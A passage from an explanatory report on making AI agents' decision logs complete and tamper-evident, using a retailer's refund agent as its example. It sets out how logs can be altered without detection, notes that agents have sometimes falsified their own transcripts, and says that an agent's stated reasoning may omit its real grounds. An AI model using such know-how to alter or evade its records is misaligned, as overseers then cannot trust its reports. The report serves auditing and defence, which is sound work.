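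An operator that only buys a model can create a milder version of the problem. Suppose the retailer publishes its agent's reasoning and a journalist quotes an embarrassing line about repeat claimants. The quickest fix is to add "do not comment on the customer's history" to the agent's instructions. Such lines would then disappear from the published reasoning, but the customer's history may still affect the agent's decisions.

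None of these experiments tested publication. The nearest evidence comes from Gema and colleagues, who told models that a system would review their reasoning. The gap between tool results and user messages changed by at most 7 points, growing for some models and shrinking for others. That is mildly reassuring, although a one-line notice is much weaker pressure than months of complaints and edited instructions. The retailer should judge changes to its agent by the decisions that follow, and set no targets for how the reasoning is worded.

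### One refusal, three records

Suppose the agent had also opened the order confirmation, which promises 30 days, before refusing the $90. The log could record the agent's full reasoning, a summary of it written by a second model, or a reason code.

| Record | Entry 2,817 | What an inspector can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | "Photo shows real damage. Delivered 20 days ago. Order email allows 30 days, rules 42 allow 14. Follow the rules. Refuse." | Dates and documents the model mentions; doubts and rejected options | The model may omit the employee's note or give a ground it did not use |
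| Generated summary | "The agent checked the delivery date against the refund rules and found the claim too late." | Whether the stated ground fits the dates and the rules | The second model may drop the conflict, sound too certain or add errors of its own |
| Reason code | "Outside refund period" | How many refusals share this ground, and since when | The agent may pick the wrong code, and one code cannot show a conflict between documents |

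The full text would lead its first reader to the faulty update. The reason code would show a support manager that such refusals had been running at 20 an hour since 14:00. The summary is not well suited to either purpose. Li and colleagues argue that summarising can remove hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They infer this from the nature of summaries and did not measure it.

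The retailer may be unable to record the agent's raw reasoning, because many developers withhold it. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on this text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. If the supplier provides only a summary, the log entry should label it as a summary. If the full text is available, the retailer does best to put a reason code in every entry and keep the full text in the internal version of the log, with any summary linked to it.

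### A rule for labelling

The log should record stated reasoning as the model's statement, apart from the facts that other systems confirm. A value counts as confirmed only if a system other than the agent produced or checked it, and the label names that system. For the lamp, the result might be:

| Content | Label |
|---|---|
| Lamp delivered on 20 February | Confirmed by the order database |
| Rules 42 in force; 20 days exceed the limit of 14 | Confirmed by the refund gateway, which repeated the date check |
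| No payment instruction | Confirmed by the payment processor |
| "Follow the rules. Refuse." | Stated by the model before acting; full text |
| "Your claim arrived after the refund period." | Written by the model on 13 March, in answer to the customer |

Any report based on the log requires the same care. The log can support the statement "The model wrote that the claim was late." The statement "The agent refused because the claim was late" adds a cause, and Li and colleagues would want the writer to say whether evidence supports that causal link or the writer is assuming it.

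If the result of the gateway's date check conflicts with the model's text, the log entry should keep both. An operator that corrects the text deletes the evidence that its agent misread a date.

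## Making the log complete and hard to alter

By midnight on 12 March, the faulty update has caused the agent to refuse 200 valid claims. An employee with write access to the log could change "rules 42" to "rules 41" in all 200 entries, making the refusals look like the model's mistakes, or delete the entries. The protections below let someone else detect the tampering, though they don't prevent it.

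### From a plain file to a hash chain

An append-only file accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. This prevents accidental changes and stops most staff from making deliberate ones. However, an inspector can't tell from a copy of the file whether old entries were changed, and so has to trust whoever administers the storage. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks protection from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. Only two of the approaches to agent records it surveys offer any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

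In a hash chain, each entry carries the hash of the one before it. An inspector who recomputes the hashes will find a break wherever someone has edited, deleted or swapped entries.

Someone who checks only the hash chain will miss two kinds of tampering. No later entry contains the hash of the last one, so someone can edit the last entry, or delete the last fifty, and the chain will still verify. And anyone who holds the whole file can change entry 2,817 in a day's log of 4,800 and then recompute the 1,983 hashes that follow it, which takes a computer well under a second.

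### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

Checking a chain means reading all of it, so to confirm that her refusal is in the log, the lamp customer would have to download the whole day's record, most of which concerns other people. A Merkle tree avoids this. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, describes it as a binary tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children.

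The log software hashes each of the day's 4,800 entries, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves 2,400 hashes, then 1,200, and so on. After 13 rounds a single hash remains, the root. To prove that entry 2,817 belongs to the log, the retailer sends the customer that entry and the hashes she needs to climb to the root. These are the hash of entry 2,818, the joint hash of entries 2,819 and 2,820, the joint hash of the next four entries, and so on up the tree:

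- number of hashes = log₂(4,800), rounded up = 13, since 2¹² is only 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192
- size of the proof = 13 × 32 bytes = 416 bytes

If her result matches the root, the entry is in the log exactly as she received it. The last 704 entries of the day need only 9 to 11 hashes because the tree is lopsided. A month's 144,000 entries would need at most 18 hashes.

A consistency proof is another short list of hashes. According to the IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), it demonstrates that a new version of a log extends an earlier one. An inspector who kept yesterday's root can therefore use it to confirm that nobody has altered yesterday's entries.

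Changing any entry, including the last, changes the root. But the retailer can rebuild the tree from altered entries, so the root protects the log only if somebody else has a copy of the original root.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the number of entries in a log and the hash that covers them. The sample in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses, consists of the log's name, a count of 20,852,163 entries, a root hash and two signatures. The retailer's checkpoint at 15:00 on 12 March would have a count of 3,000.

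The signature reveals tampering by anyone who lacks the retailer's key, and the retailer cannot later disown a checkpoint it signed. But if nobody kept the original checkpoint, the retailer can remove the refusals from the log and sign a new checkpoint. It can also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a journalist, and both would verify.

A witness closes these gaps by keeping checkpoints outside the operator's control. Under *tlog cosignature*, the witness signs a new checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with earlier ones. One witness can confirm only the version it has received, so a careful inspector asks for signatures from several. The retailer would then have to show them all the same log.

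A witness protects an entry only after receiving a checkpoint that covers that entry. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with a log of 600 entries and an outside copy of the checkpoint at entry 400. The copy revealed when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550. If the retailer sends out a checkpoint every hour and the 14:00 checkpoint covers 2,800 entries, the employee has until 15:00 to remove entry 2,817 unnoticed.

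The witness can be a time-stamping service, a public transparency log or a blockchain. These offer similar protection under different trust assumptions (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026). In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. Where a company and its auditor already agree on a time-stamping service or public log, that may well be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust. Even more simply, the retailer could email its auditor the count and the root every hour.

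A customer may ask an operator to delete her data from a log that is meant to be unalterable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to do this. The chain covers a digest of each entry's contents, and the contents are stored beside it in encrypted form. After the retention period, the operator wipes the encrypted contents and records the deletion as a new entry. The chain can still be verified, and the log still shows that the decision was made and what its outcome was.

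### What no chain can show

If only the retailer holds the hash chain, it can delete all the entries for 12 March, link 13 March to 11 March and recompute the hashes. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) makes the same point, using an embarrassing Tuesday as its example. A witness with a checkpoint from 12 March would expose the gap, but not a refusal that the log software never recorded, because the hashes cover only recorded entries.

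Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the programming agent aider. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider's harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, and then made the harness falsify entries as it wrote them. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, but the chain verified in all 28.

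Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound method can establish that every decision was correct from a log's entries, hashes and outside checkpoints alone, because the operator may have left a decision out. Suppose an agent made 4,800 correct decisions on 11 March and the log has them all. If the agent had also made a wrong decision that nobody logged, the entries, hashes and checkpoints would be the same. Any method that uses only these must therefore give the same result in both cases, and a result of "every decision was correct" would be false in the second. The proof assumes that the operator may omit entries but never invents any, which favours the operator.

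Careful reading does not help much either. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, with five rounds of work to make the changes inconspicuous. The best of three models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

### Matching the log with the payments

To test whether the log is complete, an inspector needs an independent record, written by a system that neither the agent nor its logging software controls. She checks that each event in that record has a log entry and that each log entry has a matching event in the record.

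On 11 March, a normal day, the retailer's log shows 1,440 approved refunds. The payment processor's record shows 1,440 refunds from the agent's account. Anyone who compared only the totals would stop there. When the inspector matches them one by one, by correlation identifier, payee and amount, 1,439 agree and each side has one left over:

| Unmatched item | Decision log | Payment processor |
|---|---|---|
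| C-87593, $64.00 | Approved at 23:58 | No payment on 11 March |
| $112.00 to a customer's card | No entry | Paid at 16:20 |

The $64 refund will probably turn up in the processor's record for 12 March. If it doesn't, the card may have expired, or somebody may have invented the entry. The $112 is more worrying because the money has gone and nobody has a record of why. The agent may have found a way to reach the payment software that bypasses the log, the log software may have crashed, or an employee may have used the agent's account. To narrow this down, the inspector needs the processor to record which program sent each instruction. Zhao and colleagues propose the same remedy for an unexplained email in their worked case.

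Checking the log against payments cannot reveal missing refusals. If the log had lost all 480 of a full day's wrong refusals, every payment would still match. To find missing refusals, the inspector needs the help desk's list of claims received. Each of the day's 4,800 claims on that list should have an entry in the log. The list is independent only if the agent cannot delete tickets.

Customers can hold part of the independent record themselves. In Certificate Transparency, anyone who has a signed timestamp from a log can later demand proof that the log includes the item. The IETF specification explains that if the log's operator can't supply the proof, that is evidence that the log isn't working properly. The retailer could send each customer a signed receipt with its decision. If it then dropped the 480 refusals, it would risk one of those customers asking for proof that the log includes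 hers.

#### How well the comparison works

Dai and colleagues tested how well a second record exposes alterations to programming agents' logs. They kept this record outside the harness, and it covered all traffic with the model and every process the agent started. They fixed the matching rules before the runs. Over 84 runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The search for invented content raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, and the search for missing content flagged 15 of them because the harness had dropped tool calls.

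The result depends on the exemptions, the differences that the inspector agrees in advance to ignore. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the exemptions that Dai and colleagues named beforehand left 37 false alarms. Most of these came from a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model. After they read the records and extended the list, one remained. The retailer will need exemptions too, for example for payments made around midnight. It should write them down before the period they apply to, because an exemption written afterwards could be worded to cover any discrepancy.

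Each event should also match only one entry. Dai and colleagues gave a model the matching rules and had it try to slip 100 false passages into the records. The rules rejected all 65 passages of new text but accepted all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because they checked only whether the sentence had occurred. In the second round, they also applied a stricter rule that let each genuine sentence back only one passage, and it caught all 50 attempts. At the retailer, the same trick would be to log one kettle refund twice and let both entries match one payment.

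Two records can also contain the same false information. In a further experiment, a program changed "failed" to "passed" in the output of a software test before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The outside record of the model's traffic then contained the false line too. The outside record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it included the failure code from the test program itself. The retailer should likewise compare its log with the money that moved, rather than with a second copy of the agent's messages, which could contain the same false information.

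An operator that controls both records can falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore asked the model's supplier for its own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched. The retailer's payment processor is also an outside party, but its help desk is in-house.

These tests covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to refunds. Matching payments by identifier and amount should be easier than matching free text.

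### Who should write the log

In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, the software that runs the agent is the only writer of its record. The retailer has three possible writers, and each can record different things:

| Writer | Can record | Cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its stated reasoning, the options it rejected, how it read a document | Effects it only assumes; anything it leaves out |
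| A gateway in front of its tools | Every request and its arguments, the rule applied, each permission and refusal | Actions by another route; decisions for which the agent calls no tool |
| The system acted upon, such as the payment processor | Payments that took place, by whatever route | Refused claims, reasons, policy version, the person behind a shared account |

Agents have sometimes falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the agent shouldn't be the only one writing the log. The gateway is the best place to record decisions, provided that the agent has to call a tool even to refuse a claim. If the agent can refuse a claim just by messaging the customer, the gateway has no tool call to record. The gateway should also hold the only password for the payment software, so that the agent can't use the software any other way. The payment processor's record can then be compared with the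 decision log.

Zhou built a gateway of this kind for the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. It evaluates each tool request, writes the decision to disk and only then returns permission. If the write fails, the action doesn't go ahead. The median delay was about 85 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent that decides one claim every 18 seconds. However, a full disk would stop that agent from issuing refunds, because the gateway couldn't record its decisions.

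A gateway can still record the wrong thing. Zhou's software translates requests into a common format before it hashes them, and the translation for Codex joined a command's arguments with spaces. A command to delete the file "march refunds" could therefore leave the same entry as a command to delete two files, "march" and "refunds". Zhou also made signed receipts that contradicted their log entries. The verification program accepted five of these contradictions because it checked the signature without comparing every field. It rejected them after Zhou added the comparisons.

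*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adds hardware attestation to signing and outside witnesses. A chip signs a statement of which program is running, and an inspector can check that statement against the published version of the gateway. This makes it harder to invent entries before anyone seals them, though an attacker who compromised the chip's key could still do so.

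In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that the agent calls writes the record. It encrypts a receipt for the action so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs the encrypted receipt, and submits it to a transparency log, where the owner can later collect all the receipts. This makes the record about as independent as it can be, but every service the agent uses would have to take part.

### Did the approval come before the payment?

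Suppose the log shows that an employee approved a $400 refund at 11:02:10, and the processor's record shows the payment at 11:02:15. The two records agree on payee and amount. But the employee may have approved the refund later that day, after somebody noticed that the money had gone, and backdated the entry. B uses "correspondence" for agreement between two records and "precedence" for an established order between decision and effect. A hash chain can't establish precedence here because it orders only the entries it covers, and it doesn't cover the payment.

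B accepts two ways to prove it. One is a single-use value that the action must consume:

1. When the employee approves the refund, the gateway generates a random number and stores it in the log entry.
2. The processor pays only if it receives such a number, and stores it with the payment.
3. An inspector finds the same number in both records. It did not exist before the approval and nobody could have guessed it, so the payment came later, whatever the clocks showed.

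The processor must accept each number only once, or a single approval could cover many payments. The number must also expire, perhaps after ten minutes. Otherwise someone could use an approval from March to make a payment in June, and the proof of order would still look valid.

The other way is to get outside time stamps for both the approval and the payment. A time-stamping service signs the hash of the approval together with the time, which proves that the approval existed by then. The processor also has to get a stamp when it pays, because otherwise the time of the payment is only its own claim. The method works only if the processor gets its stamp promptly. If it paid at 11:00 but got its stamp at 11:05, the payment would seem to follow an approval stamped at 11:03.

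If the retailer can do neither, the record should, according to B, state that it shows correspondence only. Zhou's gateway writes the decision before it gives permission, but its receipts can't prove this to an outsider, who has to trust the gateway and the computer it runs on. That is usually good enough for a claim on a $90 lamp. The single-use number is worth the trouble for the larger claims, where the only control is a person's prior approval.

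### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined most of these parts in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. Each log entry has eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the effects, and any delegation between agents. The entries leave out the model's reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid operators from logging it.

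The recorder chains the entries and, in the main configuration, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. It then combines each tree's root with the result for the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

Here M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t and H is the hash function. The recorder publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, so if the operator deletes a whole batch, the next published value will not match the remaining log. The log's contents stay off the blockchain. Each entry is encrypted with its own key, so the operator can decrypt, for example, three entries for an auditor without revealing the rest.

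To test the layers, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table shows how often their verification program noticed:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

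The chain caught edits and deletions everywhere except at the last entry. The Merkle tree caught those because the sealed tree still held the old hash. This works only if the tamperer has not also rebuilt the tree.

The median time to record an entry was 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. The added time was about 27 microseconds, not the 48 given in the abstract. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder prepares and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272.

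Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the blockchain fees for 100,000 entries at $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. At the same rates, the retailer's 48 batches a day would cost about 11 cents or $330, so the choice of network affects the cost far more than the software does.

The prototype also made the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for one particular policy check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct match.

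The design explicitly does not aim for a complete log, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in it. An attacker who takes over the computer can write false entries from then on, and an operator can delay publishing a root while deciding what to include. If the operator loses the encrypted contents, the blockchain proves only that a log existed. The workloads were mostly synthetic, with only 38 events from real agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that blockchains are better for disputes between strangers, but they did not test the prototype against a time-stamping service or a transparency log.

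### halo-record and witnesses for sale

Companies can use halo-record, a ready-made open-source Python package by Brian Kuan. It writes each of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data accesses and approvals as one line in a hash-chained file. An operator can add it with one line of code or import records from existing monitoring tools. Anyone can verify the chain without a key or an account. The package stores a hash and a redacted summary of each action's arguments. Zorz explains that it redacts by matching patterns common in passwords and personal data, so it could miss sensitive data in an unusual format.

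The witness in *halo-record* receives only a count of the records and the latest hash. It can detect that a day of records was deleted, but not that the operator never wrote a record. *halo-record*, the project's own page, acknowledges this gap but still presents the witness as the way to prove completeness, which is too strong a claim. To find missing entries, the operator still has to compare the log with an independent record.

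Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he stands to profit if buyers see an outside witness as essential. He is still right that a customer gains little from a witness that the vendor runs itself. Zorz quotes only Kuan for the claim that vendors adopt such logs because "it closes deals", and Kuan also says that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

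The protocol is open, so anyone can run a witness. The retailer's auditor could store 24 counts and hashes a day at almost no cost. A paid service would have to offer something more, such as a name that customers already trust. If the retailer pays for the service, those customers should ask whether the witness would report a mismatch to them or only to the retailer.

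## How often to publish

Sealed entries and outside witnesses preserve the evidence of the wrong refusals, but the agent keeps refusing valid claims until somebody reads the log. How long that takes depends equally on the refresh interval (the time between publications of new entries) and the inspection interval (the time between readings).

### From a wrong decision to its discovery

Four delays separate a wrong decision from its discovery:

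- **d**, the processing delay: the time the software takes to turn a decision into an entry ready for release
- **T**, the refresh interval
- **R**, the inspection interval
- **h**, the reading time: how long the inspector needs to find the problem once she has the entries

A decision made at a random moment waits between zero and T for the next publication, or T/2 on average. The published entry then waits between zero and R for the next inspection, or R/2 on average. If publication and inspection run on unrelated schedules, the total is:

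- mean delay = d + T/2 + R/2 + h
- longest delay = d + T + R + h

The longest delay occurs when the agent makes the decision just after one publication and the entry comes out just after an inspection.

The retailer's faulty update causes 20 wrong refusals an hour. With d and h taken as zero, this is how many customers the agent wrongly refuses before anyone finds out:

| Inspection interval | Refresh interval | Mean delay | Wrong refusals, mean | Wrong refusals, longest delay |
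|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 480 | 960 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 12.5 hours | 250 | 500 |
| 24 hours | 15 minutes | 12.1 hours | 243 | 485 |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 12.5 hours | 250 | 500 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 12.5 | 25 |

If the retailer publishes and inspects once a day, moving to hourly publication would spare 230 customers on average. Publishing every 15 minutes would spare only 7 or 8 more, whereas inspecting the hourly log every hour would spare another 230. Faster publication helps little once inspection is the slower step. If each inspection takes a support manager five minutes, hourly inspection takes two hours of staff time a day, which is probably a better use of money than a faster feed that is still inspected only once a day.

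The retailer can also find faults sooner by coordinating when it publishes with when the manager reads the log. Suppose it publishes at midnight and she reads the log at 09:00 each day. She finds the fault that began at 14:00 on 12 March after 19 hours and 380 wrong refusals. If the retailer published at 10:00 instead, she would not see the entries until 09:00 on 14 March, after 43 hours and 860 wrong refusals, although publishing and reading would each still happen once a day.

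A program that checks every batch as it comes out removes R. With a 15-minute refresh, it would raise the alarm after two or three wrong refusals on average, but a person would still have to respond. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), a talk on how Google's browser team supervises public logs of website certificates, describes automatic checks that run in near real time and on-duty engineers who aim to respond within 24 hours. With a 24-hour response time, the retailer could wrongly refuse refunds to 480 customers before anyone stepped in, however often it published the log.

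The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises the fault the first time she reads an affected entry. In the first 15-minute batch, only 5 of 50 entries would be wrong, and an inspector who reads a sample could easily miss them.

### Delays in real systems

Certificate Transparency logs have a maximum merge delay, the longest time a log may take to include a certificate after accepting it. DeBlasio (2024), in *What Chrome is thinking about CT in 2024 and beyond*, reported that every operator then used the full 24 hours that Chrome allowed. The limit was set when people thought Merkle trees took a lot of computation to build. By 2024 it mostly gave operators time to repair an outage before they broke Chrome's rules. A newer type of log can usually include entries within seconds, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the maximum merge delay of these logs to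 one minute.

Open Policy Agent is open-source software that checks requests against a company's written rules and can upload a log of its decisions. Open Policy Agent's *Configuration* gives a default wait of 5 to 10 minutes between uploads, though operators can have the software upload immediately. If an upload fails, the software retries after increasingly long pauses, according to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*. If operators limit the size or rate of the queue, the software drops whatever exceeds the limit. One optional queue holds 10,000 events. At 200 decisions an hour, the retailer would fill it in 50 hours, so an outage over a long weekend could leave permanent gaps in the log.

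Cloud companies document delays for the logs they provide to customers. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about 5 minutes, not guaranteed, for CloudTrail, which records actions in a customer's account. Microsoft gives 3 to 20 minutes for the activity logs in its Azure Monitor service. Microsoft's page opens with an average of under 10 seconds, but that covers only the last step, so a buyer should ask for the full delay from event to searchable entry.

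Microsoft has said that audit records for its Microsoft 365 office software can take from 30 minutes to 24 hours to appear. According to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, in April 2022 the company replaced its detailed table of delays with a statement that it promises no particular time, but that 60 to 90 minutes is typical for core services. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists delays of a couple of minutes for most logs of its Workspace office software, including those for the Gemini assistant, and one to six days for various summary reports. Google warns that in rare cases an event may never appear.

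Community Notes, the feature through which X users add context to posts and rate each other's notes, is the most public example and one of the slowest. It releases its notes and ratings daily. According to an older guide, from when the feature was called Birdwatch, each release leaves out the most recent 48 hours. On that schedule, researchers get a note 48 to 72 hours after it is written, or later if technical problems delay a release. Later releases also leave out deleted notes and ratings, so researchers who want those have to keep their old copies.

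The last column below shows how many wrong refusals the retailer's agent would make during each delay.

| Log | Documented delay | Wrong refusals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency, older type | Up to 24 hours (2024) | Up to 480 |
| Certificate Transparency, newer type | Up to 1 minute | Fewer than 1 |
| Open Policy Agent, default settings | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 3 |
| CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average | About 2 |
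| Azure Monitor, activity logs | 3 to 20 minutes | 1 to 7 |
| Microsoft 365, audit records | 30 minutes to 24 hours | 10 to 480 |
| Google Workspace, most logs | A couple of minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| Google Workspace, summary reports | 1 to 6 days | 480 to 2,880 |
| Community Notes, older guide | 48 to 72 hours | 960 to 1,440 |

An outside measurement provides a check on both the formula and the documentation. *How fast is CloudTrail today* (Cox, 2023) compared the time of each event with the time its log file arrived, using a week of data from the accounts of Tracebit, an intrusion detection company. The mean delay was about 2.5 minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over 5 minutes. These delays are consistent with a system that releases a file every 5 minutes, for which the mean wait is T/2, or 2.5 minutes.

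In a region with little activity, however, nearly every event took the full 5 minutes. Cox attributes this to the timer starting when the first event arrives, so an isolated event waits the whole interval. An operator whose agent makes only a few decisions a day should therefore expect a mean wait of T from such software.

Fewer than 1 in 3,000 of Cox's events took more than 10 minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing unusual about the events that were hours late. The processing delay d can be even longer. A backlog at Cloudsmith, a company that hosts software packages, delayed decision logs from the evening of 11 January 2026 until the company cleared it on the morning of 14 January (Cloudsmith, *Policy Decision logs delayed*, 2026). Cloudsmith reported no lost data. With a delay that long, about 60 hours, the retailer would have 1,200 wrong refusals before its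 staff saw the first. Each release should therefore show the time of its latest entry, so that readers don't mistake a delay in the log for a day with few decisions.

### What speed costs

An entry published within a minute of a decision may appear before anyone knows the outcome. If a refund fails two days after the retailer publishes the approval, anyone who adds up the published approvals will overstate what the retailer paid. The retailer can mark the approval as "pending" and add an entry for the outcome later, but readers then have to match the two entries.

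Readers can also miss corrections when a log is published quickly. A journalist who downloaded the log before the retailer added its correcting entries still has only the refusals. If the retailer had published more slowly, the first release would have contained both. If the retailer publishes quickly, each release should list the earlier entries it corrects.

Publishing more often also makes each batch smaller. The agent makes 4,800 decisions a day, or 50 every 15 minutes and 3 or 4 every minute. A neighbour who knows that the lamp customer sent her claim at about 14:05 would have to choose among only three or four entries in a one-minute batch, and perhaps only one would be a refusal. A daily batch protects her better only if the public version also rounds off the times, since an entry marked 14:05:09 is just as easy to find among 4,800.

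Frequent publishing also leaves less time for a person to remove private details. At 200 entries an hour, nobody can read each one before release, so software has to remove them. Open Policy Agent lets an operator write rules that erase or replace chosen fields before upload. It lists the affected fields in the entry, so readers can tell an erased field from one that never existed. Rules can't cover cases the operator didn't foresee, such as a customer typing her card number into the comment box.

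Finally, some readers can profit from seeing decisions soon after the agent makes them. If the faulty update had made the agent pay false claims for lamps, an hourly public log could have shown fraudsters, before the manager's morning inspection, which claims were succeeding. (They could also work out the $150 limit from the entries, but a slower log would reveal that too.) The risk is greatest when outsiders can read the log more often than the operator's staff do.

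### Evidence from bond trading

The American corporate bond market provides a large-scale test of publication. In July 2002 regulators began to publish the prices of trades through a reporting system called TRACE. Until then, an investor who phoned a dealer could not easily find out what others had just paid for the same bond. The regulators started with some bonds and deferred publication for others, so economists could compare the groups.

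*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) found that investors' trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds covered by TRACE and 20% for other bonds. The fall for other bonds suggests that investors used the published prices to judge offers for similar bonds. *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2007) also found that costs fell when TRACE began to publish a bond's prices. Companies that issued bonds benefited too. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* (Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin, 2022) associates publication with a fall of 0.14 percentage points in a typical new bond's yield spread, which is the extra interest its issuer pays over a benchmark. That is $140,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

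Asquith, Covert and Pathak estimate in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* that investors saved $600 million a year in trading costs, but trading did not grow. For high-yield bonds, which carry a greater risk of default, costs fell by 22.9% and trading activity by 71.1%. The size of the fall in trading is uncertain. NBER's *The Impact of Greater Transparency in Financial Markets*, which summarises an earlier version of the same research, reports that trading fell by 41.3% over 90 days in the last group of bonds that TRACE covered, with no statistically significant fall in the earlier groups.

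Publication may also have discouraged the best-informed traders. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) found that a bond's credit spread, the extra yield investors demand for the risk of default, was significantly worse at predicting whether the issuer would default within two years when the bond's trades were public. A likely reason is that research is less profitable when everyone can see the trades it leads to, so informed investors trade less and prices contain less information.

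An agent's log could have both effects. A customer whose claim was refused is in the position of the investor on the phone. She would have a much stronger case if she could see that the retailer had approved other claims made 20 days after delivery. An agent that trades or negotiates is in the position of the informed investor, and its operator may lose money by publishing its log.

The retailer can't work out from these studies how quickly to publish. They compare bonds that have published prices with bonds that don't, and none compares a 15-minute delay with a one-day delay. Bond investors also benefit from having prices while they negotiate, whereas the lamp customer could use last week's approvals nearly as well as this morning's.

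### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 ran a much smaller experiment, a contest called Alpha Arena, and published AI agents' decisions almost as they happened. It gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human intervention. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, software sent each model fresh market data every two to three minutes, and the model chose to buy, sell, hold or close. Visitors to Nof1's website could see the data a model had received, its stated reasoning and its answer.

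One of Nof1's own examples shows how much a reader could learn. At 10:10 on 19 October, New York time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet on a rise in bitcoin:

| Item in the model's answer | Value |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 bitcoin, with 20 times leverage (mostly borrowed money) |
| Price at which it would take its profit | $111,000 |
| Price at which it would accept a loss | $106,361 |
| Condition for abandoning the plan | A four-hour market indicator falls below 40 |
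| Stated confidence | 0.72 |

The model stuck to this plan through 443 consecutive evaluations. The position closed automatically after 15 hours and 44 minutes, when the price reached the target. The model had bought at $108,026 and gained about $1,840 before fees. Throughout that time, the exit plan was useful to other traders because they knew where the account would sell. If the account had been large enough to affect the market, a rival could have sold just below $111,000, or tried to push the price down to $106,361 to force a sale.

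Outsiders could also copy the trades. blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025) reported that Nof1 had published the accounts' addresses and that a service called Coinpilot let people follow the models automatically. Changpeng Zhao, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, objected that a trading strategy works best when nobody else has it. He added that if enough people followed the same AI, their combined trades could move the market and make its predictions come true for a while.

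Nof1 did not measure whether copying changed the models' results, and with accounts of about $10,000 any effect of the models' own trades was probably tiny. Nof1 had reason to accept the risk because it wanted an audience for its experiment, but a company trading for profit usually would not. One clear benefit of publicity was that anyone could check Nof1's claims against the exchange's own public record of trades.

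Nof1 could have kept most of this benefit while withholding the exit plan until the position closed. The trades would still have been visible on the exchange, but rivals would have had to guess the price at which the model would sell. However, readers would have had to trust Nof1 not to rewrite the plan once it knew the result.

### What slowness costs

A slow log can make an appeal useless for the person affected. Suppose the retailer accepts objections within 14 days of a decision. If it publishes weekly, a customer who relies on the log may have only 7 days left when she sees her entry. If it publishes monthly, most customers will see theirs after the deadline. Meanwhile, evidence disappears as customers throw away packaging and couriers delete tracking pages. The retailer can avoid most of this harm by telling each customer the decision and the reason immediately, however often it publishes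 the log.

A long interval also gives the operator time to edit the log. If the retailer seals its log only when it publishes at midnight, an employee has ten hours after the 14:00 update to change entries without breaking any seal. Sealing entries immediately solves this problem only if an outsider also holds a checkpoint.

Accidents also do more damage when checkpoints are far apart. In *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs in Chrome* (2024), DeBlasio mentions that with short merge delays, fewer entries can go missing if a log suddenly stops publishing. DeBlasio was thinking aloud, not stating Chrome's policy. The retailer could have up to 4,800 entries that no outsider can vouch for with a daily checkpoint, compared with 3 or 4 with a checkpoint every minute.

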